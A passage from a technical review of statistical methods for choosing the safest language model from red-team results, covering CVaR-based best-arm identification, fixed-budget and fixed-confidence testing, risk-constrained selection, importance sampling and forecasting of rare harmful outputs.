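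A cutoff that grows with the number of tests is less sensitive to wrong assumed values. In the same experiment, a third version used the wrong values but added N^0.3 (about 16 when N is 10,000) to the cutoff. It did almost as well as the version with the better values. Kagrecha and colleagues' fully *distribution-oblivious* algorithms use no assumed values and set the cutoff to b = n^g after n tests of an arm, for some g between 0 and 1/2.

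The drawback is that the error probability falls more slowly as the budget grows. In the bound for these algorithms, the exponent grows as N^(1−2g) instead of N. With g = 0.3, the value in the 2020 experiments, doubling the budget multiplies the exponent by about 1.3. An error probability of 1% would fall to about 0.2%, instead of the 0.01% it would reach if the exponent grew as N. A smaller g makes the error probability fall faster, but the cutoff takes longer to become high enough, so the guarantee begins later. For three candidates with B = 100, r = 2, q = 1% and a smallest gap of 10 points, the guarantee at g = 0.3 begins only after about 40 trillion tests.

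The algorithms did much better in simulations than one would expect from such numbers. In the 2019 paper, Kagrecha and colleagues compared ten arms, five with heavy tails and five with light ones. The oblivious version of successive rejects made errors almost exactly as often as a version given the tail limit and the smallest gap. The 2020 paper repeated each simulation 50,000 times. There, plain estimates did as well as capped ones when all ten arms had light tails, but markedly worse when all had heavy tails.

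The 2020 paper also evaluates an estimator without a cap, which divides the tests into bins, estimates CVaR in each and takes the median. It did well with heavy tails and badly with light ones. It looks unsuitable for red-team results at the bin sizes used in the experiments. With 3,000 tests and g = 0.3, each bin would contain 11 tests. Even Model A, which fails in 5% of tests, would have no failures in 57% of its bins, so the median would be 0 for all three models.

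Capping lowers the estimates of heavy-tailed arms the most, which is a concern when selecting for safety. In two further simulations with a weighted sum of mean and CVaR, growing the cutoff slowly helped when the best arm had the heaviest tail and hurt when it had the lightest. For an evaluator looking for the model without rare catastrophes, the best arm usually has the lightest tail. If the harm scale has a real maximum, it's better not to cap below it.

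### Selecting by how heavy the tail is

When the tail fraction is very small, a sample may contain no tail results. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, propose inferring the extreme tail from less extreme results. They assume that every candidate's losses have a heavy tail, meaning that for large x, the chance of a loss above x falls roughly as x^(−1/β), where β is the *tail index*. A larger β means a heavier tail. Their first theorem is that if one candidate has a smaller β than all the others, it also has the lowest VaR and CVaR once the tail fraction is small enough.

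The estimate of β is the average of log(loss/γ) over all losses above a threshold γ. This threshold is much lower than the VaR at an extreme tail fraction. With 10,000 tests and the setting used in the paper's experiments, about 16% of losses exceed it. The estimate therefore uses far more of the data than a CVaR at q = 1% would, but its accuracy depends on the tail keeping the same shape further out.

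The TIRO sampling rule starts with 100 tests of each candidate. It then repeatedly estimates every β, calculates the best division of tests for those estimates, and runs another batch of 100 tests to bring the actual division as close to that target as possible. When the budget runs out, it picks the candidate with the smallest estimated β. Unlike successive rejects, it never drops a candidate permanently.

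The best division is the one that makes the probability of a wrong choice fall fastest. For a fixed division in which candidate i gets a share wᵢ of the tests, that probability is roughly exp(−N^δ 𝒢(w)), where δ is a setting between 1/2 and 1 (0.8 in the experiments). With b for the best candidate, the rate is

$$\mathcal{G}(w) = \min_{i\ne b}\left[\,w_b\,D(\bar\beta_i,\beta_b) + w_i\,D(\bar\beta_i,\beta_i)\right], \qquad D(x,y)=\frac{x}{y}-\ln\frac{x}{y}-1$$

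where β̄ᵢ is an average of the two tail indices β_b and βᵢ that depends on their shares of the tests. The bracket measures how unlikely it is that the best candidate and candidate i produce results that make their tails look equally heavy. TIRO maximises the smallest of these values, so it gives more tests to the pair that is easiest to confuse.

If two candidates share the smallest β, TIRO does little better than toss a coin between them, however large the budget. An improved version, I-TIRO, also uses each candidate's VaR at an ordinary level. With the level in the experiments, it estimates an extreme VaR as

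$$\mathrm{VaR}_q \approx \mathrm{VaR}_{10\%}\times\left(\frac{0.1}{q}\right)^{\beta}$$

and picks the candidate with the lowest result. If the VaR at 10% is 5 and β is 0.25, for example, the VaR at 0.01% is about 28.

Ahn and Kim simulated ten alternatives with equal mean losses, so selecting by mean would have been useless. They used three families of heavy-tailed distributions and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. They compared TIRO and I-TIRO with two methods that also adjusted the division of tests as results came in, one selecting by the share of losses above a threshold and the other by VaR. Without ties, TIRO and I-TIRO made fewer errors than both methods in every setting, and the difference grew with the budget. With ties, I-TIRO still did better in every comparison, while TIRO failed, as expected from the theory. The experiments did not include CVaR-SR.

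All the simulated losses satisfied the heavy-tail assumption, but red-team scores usually don't. Scores on a scale that stops at 100 can't have a heavy tail, and Ahn and Kim say their approach doesn't work for light tails. Most harm scores are also 0. If a model fails in 0.2% of tests, nearly all of the worst 16% of its scores are 0, which leaves no tail to measure. The method could suit a quantity with no upper limit, such as output length or financial loss, but Zhou's results on the tail shapes of language models were unstable, which is a reason for caution.

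The advantage over plain CVaR estimates also requires a very small q. The theorem comparing the two applies roughly when q is below 1/√N, a boundary Ahn and Kim present as a practical guide, not an exact limit. For 12,000 tests the boundary is about 0.9%, so an evaluator using q = 1% would be just above it.

### When the budget may change

An evaluator using successive rejects must know the budget N in advance, because it determines the phase lengths. But a client may cut a project short or find money for more tests. Equal allocation can handle either change if the evaluator tests the candidates in rotation. Elimination methods are usually adapted by restarting them with double the budget each time, but the common versions discard earlier results, which is a serious loss when an evaluator sees only one tail result per hundred tests.

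Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2026), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, avoid both problems when selecting by mean. Their Simple Tracking algorithm uses the current estimates to set a target share of tests for every arm, with larger shares for arms that look close to the best. It then tests the arm furthest below its target. The algorithm keeps every result and can stop at any time. They have no proof for Simple Tracking, but they prove that Almost Tracking, a version that works in batches, is within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case rate.

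Simulations compared the algorithms on ten problems with 40 arms each, scoring them by how fast errors became rarer relative to the difficulty of the problem. In the worst of the ten problems, Simple Tracking scored 0.537 and Almost Tracking 0.509. Successive rejects scored 0.456, even though it knew the budget, and its restarting version scored 0.234. Under a second measure of difficulty, which suits successive rejects, Simple Tracking, Almost Tracking and successive rejects scored almost the same.

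An evaluator could run Simple Tracking with CVaR estimates in place of means, but the proofs cover only means, and only for scores with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A candidate that hasn't failed yet would have an estimated CVaR of 0 and look like the best, so a reasonable precaution is to give every candidate a few hundred tests before tracking begins.

Goldberger (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* that no algorithm for selecting by mean among three or more arms is best for every set of candidates. The benchmark is a tester who knows all the means beforehand and divides the tests in the best fixed proportions. Every algorithm has a smaller error exponent than this tester on at least one problem. With normally distributed scores, the shortfall on that problem is at least 15% for three arms and 45% for ten.

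Goldberger's theorem also covers yes-or-no scores. For these, the mean and CVaR rank candidates the same way when failures are rarer than q, so the result probably extends to CVaR. If it does, the choice between successive rejects, equal allocation and tracking depends on what kinds of candidates the evaluator expects, which is another reason to simulate before testing.

### Turning a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one

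*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to use a fixed-confidence algorithm with a fixed budget. Its procedure, FC2FB, divides the budget into equal stages. The first stage runs the algorithm with an extremely small permitted error probability δ. If the algorithm hasn't stopped when the stage ends, FC2FB cuts it off and starts again with a larger δ. It accepts the first answer that the algorithm reaches without being cut off.

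To reach a given reliability, FC2FB needs more tests than the original algorithm by only logarithmic factors. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is never much harder than fixed confidence. It can be slightly harder, because on some problems every fixed-budget algorithm needs an extra logarithmic factor, a 2016 result by Carpentier and Locatelli that they cite.

The analysis of FC2FB covers selection by mean, but the conversion uses only the original algorithm's error probability and stopping time. It should therefore also work with a fixed-confidence algorithm for CVaR that has suitable guarantees for both. For rare failures, though, the logarithmic factors substantially increase the number of tests needed. With three candidates, 12,000 tests and the recommended settings, FC2FB has 11 stages of 1,090 tests. If each stage starts afresh and divides its tests equally, each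 candidate gets about 363 tests per stage, and fewer than four of those results fall in its worst 1%.

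## Testing until a required confidence is reached

An evaluator who spends a fixed budget usually can't say how reliable the resulting choice is. Fixed-confidence methods keep the probability of a wrong choice at or below a chosen level δ, and they stop testing based on the results. Testing ends early if one candidate is clearly the safest, but it can take very long if the top two are nearly equal.

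### Elimination by confidence intervals

The simplest method keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's CVaR. In each round, the evaluator tests every remaining candidate, updates the intervals, and drops any candidate whose lower bound is above another candidate's upper bound. Testing ends when one candidate remains. As long as every interval contains the true CVaR, this rule never drops the safest candidate. That candidate's lower bound is at most its true CVaR, which is below the other candidates' true CVaRs and therefore below their upper bounds.

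The cost follows from how quickly the intervals shrink. For severities between 0 and 1, n tests give an estimate with an error of at most about

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln(1/\delta)}{q\,n}}$$

where c covers constants and slowly growing terms. The interval extends by w on either side of the estimate, and the estimate itself can be off by w. In the worst case, a bad candidate's lower bound is therefore 2w below its true CVaR, and the safest candidate's upper bound is 2w above its own. The two intervals must separate once 4w is smaller than the gap Δ. Solving for n gives 16c ln(1/δ)/(qΔ²) tests of that candidate. The safest candidate stays until its closest rival drops out, so it needs as many tests as that rival. Adding up all the candidates gives

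$$N \approx \frac{16\,c\,\ln(1/\delta)}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where the safest candidate counts with the gap of its closest rival.

For Models A, B and C at q = 1%, the gaps are 0.1 for B and 0.235 for C, so the terms of the sum are 100 for A, 100 for B and 18 for C. The total is 218, compared with 300 if Model C stayed to the end. Halving the error probability δ only slightly increases the amount of testing needed.

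### Why the intervals must hold at every look

An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the evaluator checks it once, after a number of tests fixed in advance. During elimination, the evaluator checks it repeatedly and acts the first time two candidates separate. For roughly normal estimates, a 95% interval misses the true value at least once in five equally spaced checks about 14% of the time, and in twenty checks about 25% of the time. With unlimited checks, it is certain to miss eventually. The CVaR bounds that Tan and colleagues collect are for a single sample size, so their stated confidence doesn't hold if an evaluator recalculates them after every test.

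One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and divide δ among all the intervals they produce. With 20 looks at three candidates and δ = 5%, each interval may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/60. This adds relatively few tests because the number required depends on δ only through a logarithm. With the conservative bound that Kagrecha and colleagues use, however, separating Models A and B this way would take about 16 million tests of each.

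The other remedy is an *anytime-valid* interval, which contains the true value at every sample size at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Hou, Tan and Zhong (2022), in *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification*, use a simple version for means and variances. After t steps in total and T tests of one of K arms, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2T}\ln\frac{2Kt^4}{\delta}}$$

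The factor t⁴ makes the chance of a miss at step t fall fast enough that these chances add up to at most δ over all steps.

Agrawal and colleagues give anytime-valid intervals for CVaR itself. For each possible CVaR value, they find the distribution with that CVaR that is closest to the observed results in KL divergence. The interval contains every value for which n times this divergence is at most about ln(1/δ) + 3 ln n, where n is the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and δ = 5%, that limit is about 31, compared with about 1.9 for an ordinary 95% interval. The width grows roughly with the square root of the limit, so allowing testers to check the results at any time makes the interval about four times as wide. These intervals are still typically narrower than those from the usual method of capping the scores, which requires estimating the VaR first and then the average beyond it.

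### The optimal method

Agrawal and colleagues also prove how few tests any fixed-confidence method can use on average, and give an algorithm that approaches this limit. A method that errs with probability at most δ on every permitted set of candidates needs on average at least

$$\frac{1}{V}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}, \qquad V = \max_{t}\ \min_{\nu}\ \sum_{a=1}^{K} t_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\nu_a)$$

tests. Here μₐ is the true distribution of candidate a, and tₐ is its share of the tests. The minimum is over every alternative ν, meaning a set of K distributions in which a different candidate is the safest. The sum is the average evidence per test against that alternative. V is the evidence per test against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the evaluator divides the tests in the best possible way.

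The only alternatives that matter make the safest candidate worse and one rival better until their CVaRs are equal. For Models A and B, on a harm scale that stops at 100, the alternative that is hardest to rule out gives both a CVaR of about 12. In it, Model A has a hidden 0.022% chance of scoring 100, and Model B fails in 0.12% of tests instead of 0.2%. One test of either model provides about 0.00022 of evidence against this alternative. Model C is much easier to rule out, because a test of C provides about 24 times as much evidence that its CVaR is above Model A's.

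The best division gives about 36% of the tests to A, 60% to B and 4% to C. V is then about 0.00021, and the minimum for δ = 5% is about 7,500 tests in total, compared with about 12,500 with equal shares. Model B gets the most tests because the comparison depends on counting its rare failures.

The evaluator can't calculate V or the best shares in advance, because both depend on the true distributions. The algorithm therefore uses the results so far in their place:

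- *Sampling rule.* It calculates the best shares for the observed distributions and tests a candidate that is behind its share. It also gives every candidate a slowly growing minimum number of tests, so that one with an unlucky severe failure early on gets a chance to recover.
- *Stopping rule.* It adds up the evidence against the hardest remaining alternative and stops once the total reaches ln((K − 1)/δ) + 5 ln(n + 1) + 2, where n is the number of tests so far. The middle term pays for checking after every test.
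- *Recommendation rule.* It picks the candidate with the lowest estimated CVaR.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the algorithm errs with probability at most δ. As δ approaches zero, the average number of tests divided by ln(1/δ) approaches the lower limit, 1/V. If severity has no known maximum, the proof requires the limit B on the average of the scores raised to a power.

Recalculating the shares after every test is slow because the total computing time grows with the square of the number of tests. A variant recalculates them only at widely spaced times, which makes the computing time almost proportional to the number of tests but increases the number of tests needed by a small factor that the evaluator can choose.

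### How many tests the method used

The guarantee is for very small values of δ, so Agrawal and colleagues ran simulations to see whether it also holds at ordinary values. They compared three heavy-tailed arms whose CVaRs over the worst 40% of outcomes were −0.14, 0.97 and 1.55. For these arms 1/V was 49.7, so the lower limit at δ = 5% is 49.7 × ln 5, or about 80 tests.

Even with ideal shares, reaching the theorem's threshold would take about 2,200 tests, nearly 30 times the lower limit. The 1,000 simulated runs used a smaller threshold, ln((1 + ln n)/δ), for which the same calculation gives about 240 tests. Agrawal and colleagues found that the average number of tests came close to the lower limit once they allowed for the threshold. The smaller threshold has not been proven valid, but they saw no mistakes, so it also appears to be cautious.

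In a second simulation, which added copies of the worse of two arms, the number of tests grew in proportion to the number of arms. The theory allows some terms to grow with the fourth power of the number of arms.

A 40% tail is far less extreme than the tails that matter in red-teaming. The worst 40% of 80 tests contains 32 results, but an evaluator would need 3,200 tests to get 32 results in the worst 1%. If the gaps stayed the same, moving from q = 40% to q = 1% would require about 40 times as many tests on a harm scale with a maximum. With only the kind of limit that the simulation assumed, it could require nearly 8,000 times as many in the worst case.

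For Models A, B and C at q = 1%, the same calculation gives a total of about 25,000 tests with the lighter threshold and about 320,000 with the one in the theorem. This assumes that both thresholds carry over to a harm scale that stops at 100.

### Earlier guarantees and other risk measures

Older work often allows a small error in the choice. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) method has probability at least 1 − δ of picking a candidate whose risk is within ε of the lowest. When two candidates are almost tied, the method can stop testing without finding out which is slightly better.

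Yu and Nikolova (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Risk-Averse Bandit-Arm Selection*, conclude that finding the arm with the least risk takes not many more tests than finding the one with the highest mean. That depends on the tail fraction. For CVaR and scores between 0 and 1, their theorem requires about

$$\frac{32\,\ln(4K/\delta)}{q\,\varepsilon^2}$$

tests per arm, which has the same dependence on q and the error as the elimination method. With three candidates, q = 1%, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is about 1.75 million tests each.

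Yu and Nikolova's bound for VaR grows as 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), where δ is the error probability, so reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% takes ten times as many tests. Both results also assume a smooth density, which red-team scores lack.

David and Shimkin, in *Pure Exploration for Max-Quantile Bandits*, remove the 1/δ for VaR and need no smoothness for their algorithms. They measure the gap in probability. For example, if the safest candidate exceeds its VaR in 1% of tests and a rival exceeds the same severity in 1.5%, the gap is 0.005. For some sets of arms with continuous scores, every algorithm needs at least about

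$$\frac{q(1-q)}{2\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\delta}$$

tests for each rival, or 420 in this example at δ = 5%. But their algorithm matches this limit only when the aim is to find high values near the top of the distribution. Finding the lowest VaR of harm at q = 1% is the opposite case, and there its guarantee loses the factor q and requires roughly 100 times as many tests, apart from constants and logarithms. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) gives an elimination algorithm that finds the exact best arm by VaR and is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

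Ahmadipour and Garivier adapt the optimal method for CVaR to entropic value-at-risk (EVaR). The lower limit has the same form, with alternatives defined by EVaR, and their algorithm approaches that limit as δ approaches zero. They assume scores between 0 and 1, which suits a harm scale with a maximum.

### The most useful model below a risk limit

A model that refuses every request scores 0 on every red-team test, so it ranks as the safest in any comparison by CVaR. A model that refuses only some requests can also rank as the safest. Suppose Model C's developer makes it refuse nine out of ten requests at random. Its failures become ten times rarer, and its CVaR at q = 1% falls from 33.5 to 3.5. It then replaces Model A as the safest of the three, so a hospital that followed the ranking would choose an assistant that refuses to help most patients.

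A more practical rule is to pick the most useful model among those with a CVaR below a set limit. Usefulness could be the share of ordinary requests that a model handles correctly, measured on separate tests. The evaluator often doesn't need to learn both a candidate's usefulness and its CVaR.

Hou and colleagues solve a version of this problem in which the risk measure is the variance of the scores. Their algorithm, VA-LUCB, sorts the arms by their risk intervals. It drops an arm once the whole interval is above the limit. Among the rest, it keeps testing the arm with the highest average reward and the strongest challenger, the one with the highest upper bound on its reward. It stops when an arm is definitely within the limit and no other arm that might be within the limit could still have a higher reward. The number of tests depends on what the algorithm has to establish about each kind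 of candidate:

| Candidate | What the tests must show | What determines the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The right choice | It is within the limit and the most useful such model | The smaller of its two gaps |
| Within the limit, less useful | It is less useful | The usefulness gap |
| Over the limit, more useful | It is over the limit | The distance from the limit |
| Over the limit, less useful | Either one | Whichever gap is easier to detect |

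Hou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat VA-LUCB by more than a logarithmic factor, apart from constants that depend on the problem. In their hardest simulated comparison, VA-LUCB needed about 32% fewer tests than an adapted version of the method in *PAC Bandits with Risk Constraints* (David, Szörényi and colleagues, 2018). The original method limits a quantile and accepts an arm that nearly meets the limit. The adapted version also had to know the gaps in advance, which VA-LUCB doesn't require. Hou and colleagues note that their approach can use CVaR instead of variance if suitable confidence bounds are available.

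VA-LUCB assumes that every test measures both reward and risk. Red-teaming doesn't fit this assumption, because an attack shows little about how well a model helps ordinary users. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) lets the evaluator choose on each test whether to measure an arm's performance or check it against one of the constraints. Its motivating example is drug discovery, where chemists measure potency and toxicity in separate experiments.

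Cai and Kandasamy show that finishing one kind of test before starting the other can waste many tests. An evaluator who first finds all the models within the safety limit may spend thousands of red-team tests on a borderline model that is obviously not useful enough. One who first ranks the models by usefulness may spend many tests separating two excellent models that are both clearly unsafe. Their algorithm runs both kinds of test side by side and drops each candidate for whichever reason is easier to establish. It matches their lower bound as δ approaches zero.

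The choice of test matters even more when harm is rare, because detecting a gap in CVaR takes about 1/q times as many tests as detecting an equally large gap in an average. Suppose the limit on CVaR is 15 and Models A, B and C handle 70%, 80% and 50% of ordinary requests correctly. Model B is the most useful, so only red-teaming can rule it out. Model A also needs red-teaming, to show that it is within the limit. Once A has passed, fewer than 100 ordinary requests to each of A and C are enough to rule out C without red-teaming it.

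An evaluator can also set several limits, such as one for cyberattacks and one for medical advice. The evaluator can reject a model after showing that it breaks any one limit, but needs evidence on every limit to approve it. The algorithm therefore concentrates on the limit a model seems most likely to break.

The proofs by Cai and Kandasamy cover limits on averages, and extending them to CVaR is an inference. The minimum formula for CVaR offers a way to do this. Any threshold v gives a total that is at least as high as the CVaR, so an evaluator can fix v in advance and require that

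$$v + \frac{E(X-v)_+}{q} \le \text{limit}$$

This is a condition on an average, and any model that meets it has a CVaR within the limit. With v = 10, the totals for Models A, B and C are 10, 28 and 34.5, so only A passes a limit of 15, which is correct. But a safe model can fail if v is badly chosen. With v = 0, Model A's total is 50, which is over the limit.

The number of tests needed also depends on how close the limit is to a model's CVaR. A limit of 15 is 5 points from the CVaRs of both A and B. If the limit were 11, Model A's CVaR would be only 1 point below it, and showing that Model A passes would take about 25 times as many tests. The people responsible should still set the limit according to how much harm they can accept, but they should know that testing may never give a clear result for a model very close to it.

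### When no candidate passes

The algorithms of Hou and colleagues and of Cai and Kandasamy can both return the result that no candidate is within the limit, and the guarantee covers this result too. Other methods always choose a candidate, even when none is within the limit. In that case, *Constrained Pure Exploration Multi-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget* (2022) compares the candidates on the constrained quantity itself, and *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020) switches to the candidate with the lowest CVaR.

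Falling back on the candidate with the lowest CVaR makes sense when the evaluator has to use one of the candidates, for example to replace an even more dangerous system. If the evaluator can reject them all, the fallback defeats the purpose of the limit. It also brings back the original problem, because the candidate it selects may be the one that refuses most requests.

The budget can also run out while a candidate's interval still includes the limit, which leaves the result unclear. The candidate may still be safe, but approving it would mean accepting a risk that the tests haven't ruled out. The evaluator should decide before testing whether an unclear result counts as a failure. It probably should for a model with access to patients.

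### When to prefer fixed confidence

Testing until a required confidence is reached works well when the tests are automated and cheap, or when other people have to rely on the choice. It also saves money if the models' tail risks turn out to differ widely. A fixed budget is more suitable when the testing is done by expert red-teamers or the decision has a deadline.

However, the guarantee requires far more testing. The proven stopping rule implies 320,000 tests for Models A, B and C, compared with the 5,000 of each calculated for telling A from B. The smaller figure applies only to those two models, while the stopping rule also protects against every other set of models that could have produced similar results, including those with severe failures that haven't appeared yet.

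An evaluator can derive a budget from a required confidence, but only with information that they rarely have. *Functional Bandits* (Tran-Thanh and Yu, 2018) gives a formula for doing this with an elimination method that works with many risk measures, but using it requires knowing the smallest gap between the best arm and any other.

Fixed-confidence testing can run in batches. Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, study methods that change their plan only between batches, and prove a minimum number of batches that any method needs to keep the number of tests low. For red-teaming, a few large batches are much easier to organise than a new decision after every attack.

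An evaluator can combine the two approaches by setting a maximum number of tests and a gap, δ, small enough to count as a tie. Testing stops as soon as the intervals separate the candidates or show that the remaining ones are tied. If neither has happened when the maximum is reached, the evaluator can report the remaining candidates with their intervals, and the choice between them can be based on other considerations, such as usefulness or price.

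## Learning more about rare failures from each test

At q = 1%, about 99 in 100 tests fall outside the tail, however well an evaluator divides them among the candidates. An evaluator can learn more from the same budget by making failures more common and correcting for it afterwards. Other methods extrapolate from queries that came close to failing, or use one candidate's results to learn about another.

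### Importance sampling

Suppose a candidate gives a harmful answer to a query once in 10,000 outputs. Estimating that rate with a typical error of 30% takes about 110,000 outputs. *Importance sampling* draws outputs from a second model, called the *proposal*, which gives harmful answers much more often. The evaluator then weights each output to reflect how likely the candidate was to produce it.

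Let p(x) be the probability that the candidate produces output x, let g(x) be the same probability for the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The candidate's harm rate is

$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,h(x)$$

Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged, but the right-hand side is now an average over the proposal's outputs. The evaluator can therefore draw n outputs from the proposal and calculate

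$$\hat P = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

This estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the candidate can. How far a single estimate strays from the truth depends on the weights p(x)/g(x), because the variance of each term is

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,h(x)}{g(x)} - P^2$$

The variance is zero if the proposal produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the candidate does. Every weight then equals P, so a single output gives P exactly. Nobody can sample from this proposal in practice, but a rough approximation helps a lot. If the proposal produces harmful outputs 20% of the time, in the candidate's proportions, every harmful output has a weight of 0.0005, and about 45 outputs are as informative as the 110,000.

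The method works badly when the proposal rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose one kind makes up half of the candidate's harmful outputs, but the proposal produces it only once in 100,000 outputs. In 99.5% of runs with 500 outputs, that kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other runs, it appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, but an evaluator who runs the method once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

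### Results on five open models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on their 313 harmful queries and five open models, using an altered copy of each model as its proposal. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. 500 outputs per query were enough to estimate harm rates around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless queries, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

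Repeated sampling reversed the safety ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only after about 1,000 outputs per query. The test used plain sampling and took more than three million outputs per model. Such a comparison would take much less compute with importance sampling.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain outputs per query and excluded queries that produced no harmful outputs in that sample. Even when ten of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. One of their estimates for Phi-4, another of the five models, is five in a trillion, which is too rare to confirm in practice by plain sampling.

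Angell and colleagues also had another model reword that query 25 times without attempting an attack, and the worst wording had a harm rate of 0.15%. Rewording often changed harm rates by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one query is weak evidence about a model as a whole. An evaluator who saves outputs through importance sampling should therefore use most of them to test more queries.

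The evaluator must also be able to calculate the probability of each output under both models, and the procedure that Angell and colleagues use to make the proposal requires the candidate's parameters, so outside testers can't use the method on most commercial models. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to conversations that multiplies the importance weights from successive turns, but these products soon become very uneven. If the weight from one turn has a variance equal to its squared mean, the variance of the product after ten independent turns is about 1,000 times its squared mean.

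Each candidate needs its own proposal, and a proposal that misses a kind of failure usually makes its candidate look safer. The evaluator could therefore pick the model with the worst proposal. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found an extreme form of this error in small transformer models. For events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

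Parulekar and Liu also found that the best estimator depends on how heavily one penalises underestimates. One method tended to overestimate, but its errors varied less between events. That consistency may matter more for ranking, since an error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their order.

### From harm rates to CVaR

Angell and colleagues estimate the rate of a yes-or-no outcome, but the same weights should work for CVaR. With wᵢ for the weight p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ) and Xᵢ for the severity of output i, the minimum formula becomes

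$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_q = \min_v\left[\,v + \frac{1}{qn}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(X_i - v)_+\right]$$

This is an inference from the two formulas, and Angell and colleagues did not test it. If half of the proposal's outputs fall in the candidate's tail with equal weights of 2q, the weighted excess has a variance of at most 2q² for severities between 0 and 1. The number of outputs needed then grows as 1/Δ² instead of 1/(qΔ²), so a smaller tail doesn't require more outputs. The lower bounds that contain 1/q don't rule this out, because they apply to tests of the candidate itself.

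Reweighting outputs doesn't help if the failures are concentrated in a few rare queries. In that case, the evaluator can reweight the queries instead, which needs no access to the model. Suppose all of Model B's failures come from one category that makes up 2% of the attacks, and it fails on 10% of those attacks. An evaluator with 1,000 tests could draw half of them from this category, giving each a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each of the others a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The category then produces about 50 failures instead of two. The estimated failure rate has a typical error of 13% of the true rate, and matching that precision without reweighting would take nearly 28,000 tests.

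The evaluator has to guess the right category, perhaps from a pilot. A single failure among the other 500 tests would have 49 times the weight of a failure inside the category and would roughly double Model B's estimated failure rate. Removing such a result as an outlier would be a mistake, because it may be the first sign of a failure the evaluator didn't expect. All candidates should get the same mix of categories, or at least enough tests in every category to estimate each candidate's failure rate there.

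### Copying the promising partial outputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal because it samples only from the candidate. The method pauses generation at set points and sorts the unfinished outputs into groups by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies outputs in the small groups, drops some in the large ones, and then resumes generation.

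Suppose 100 unfinished outputs each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The method could continue 50 outputs copied from those two and 50 from the other 98. The first 50 share a total weight of 0.02, so each has 0.0004. The other 50 share the remaining 0.98, so each has 0.0196. If five of the first 50 become harmful and none of the others do, the estimated harm rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

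Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the outputs, and that poor grouping only makes it less precise. They also show that the same outputs still give unbiased estimates if the definition of harm changes later, whereas a proposal built for one definition may fail for another. This suits an evaluator who wants to recalculate CVaR under several harm scales. But the method sorts the outputs using the model's internal representations, so the evaluator still needs access to them.

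### Forecasting the worst query from less harmful ones

The second approach is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will respond to the worst of many thousands of queries after testing it on a few hundred. They use each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single output to it shows the behaviour being tested for. This probability is informative even for queries that have never produced harm, because it could be one in a million for one such query and one in ten thousand for another.

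The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at the high end:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution it is based on. One query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n. Solving for that score gives −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion turns it back into a probability.

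For example, suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour in about 1.7% of outputs.

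Extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors. If the exponent for one query in 1,000 were 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%. A threefold error in the test set would become an almost sixfold error in the forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used four Claude models, two of them base models, with up to 1,000 queries for fitting and 10,000 to 90,000 for checking the forecasts. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

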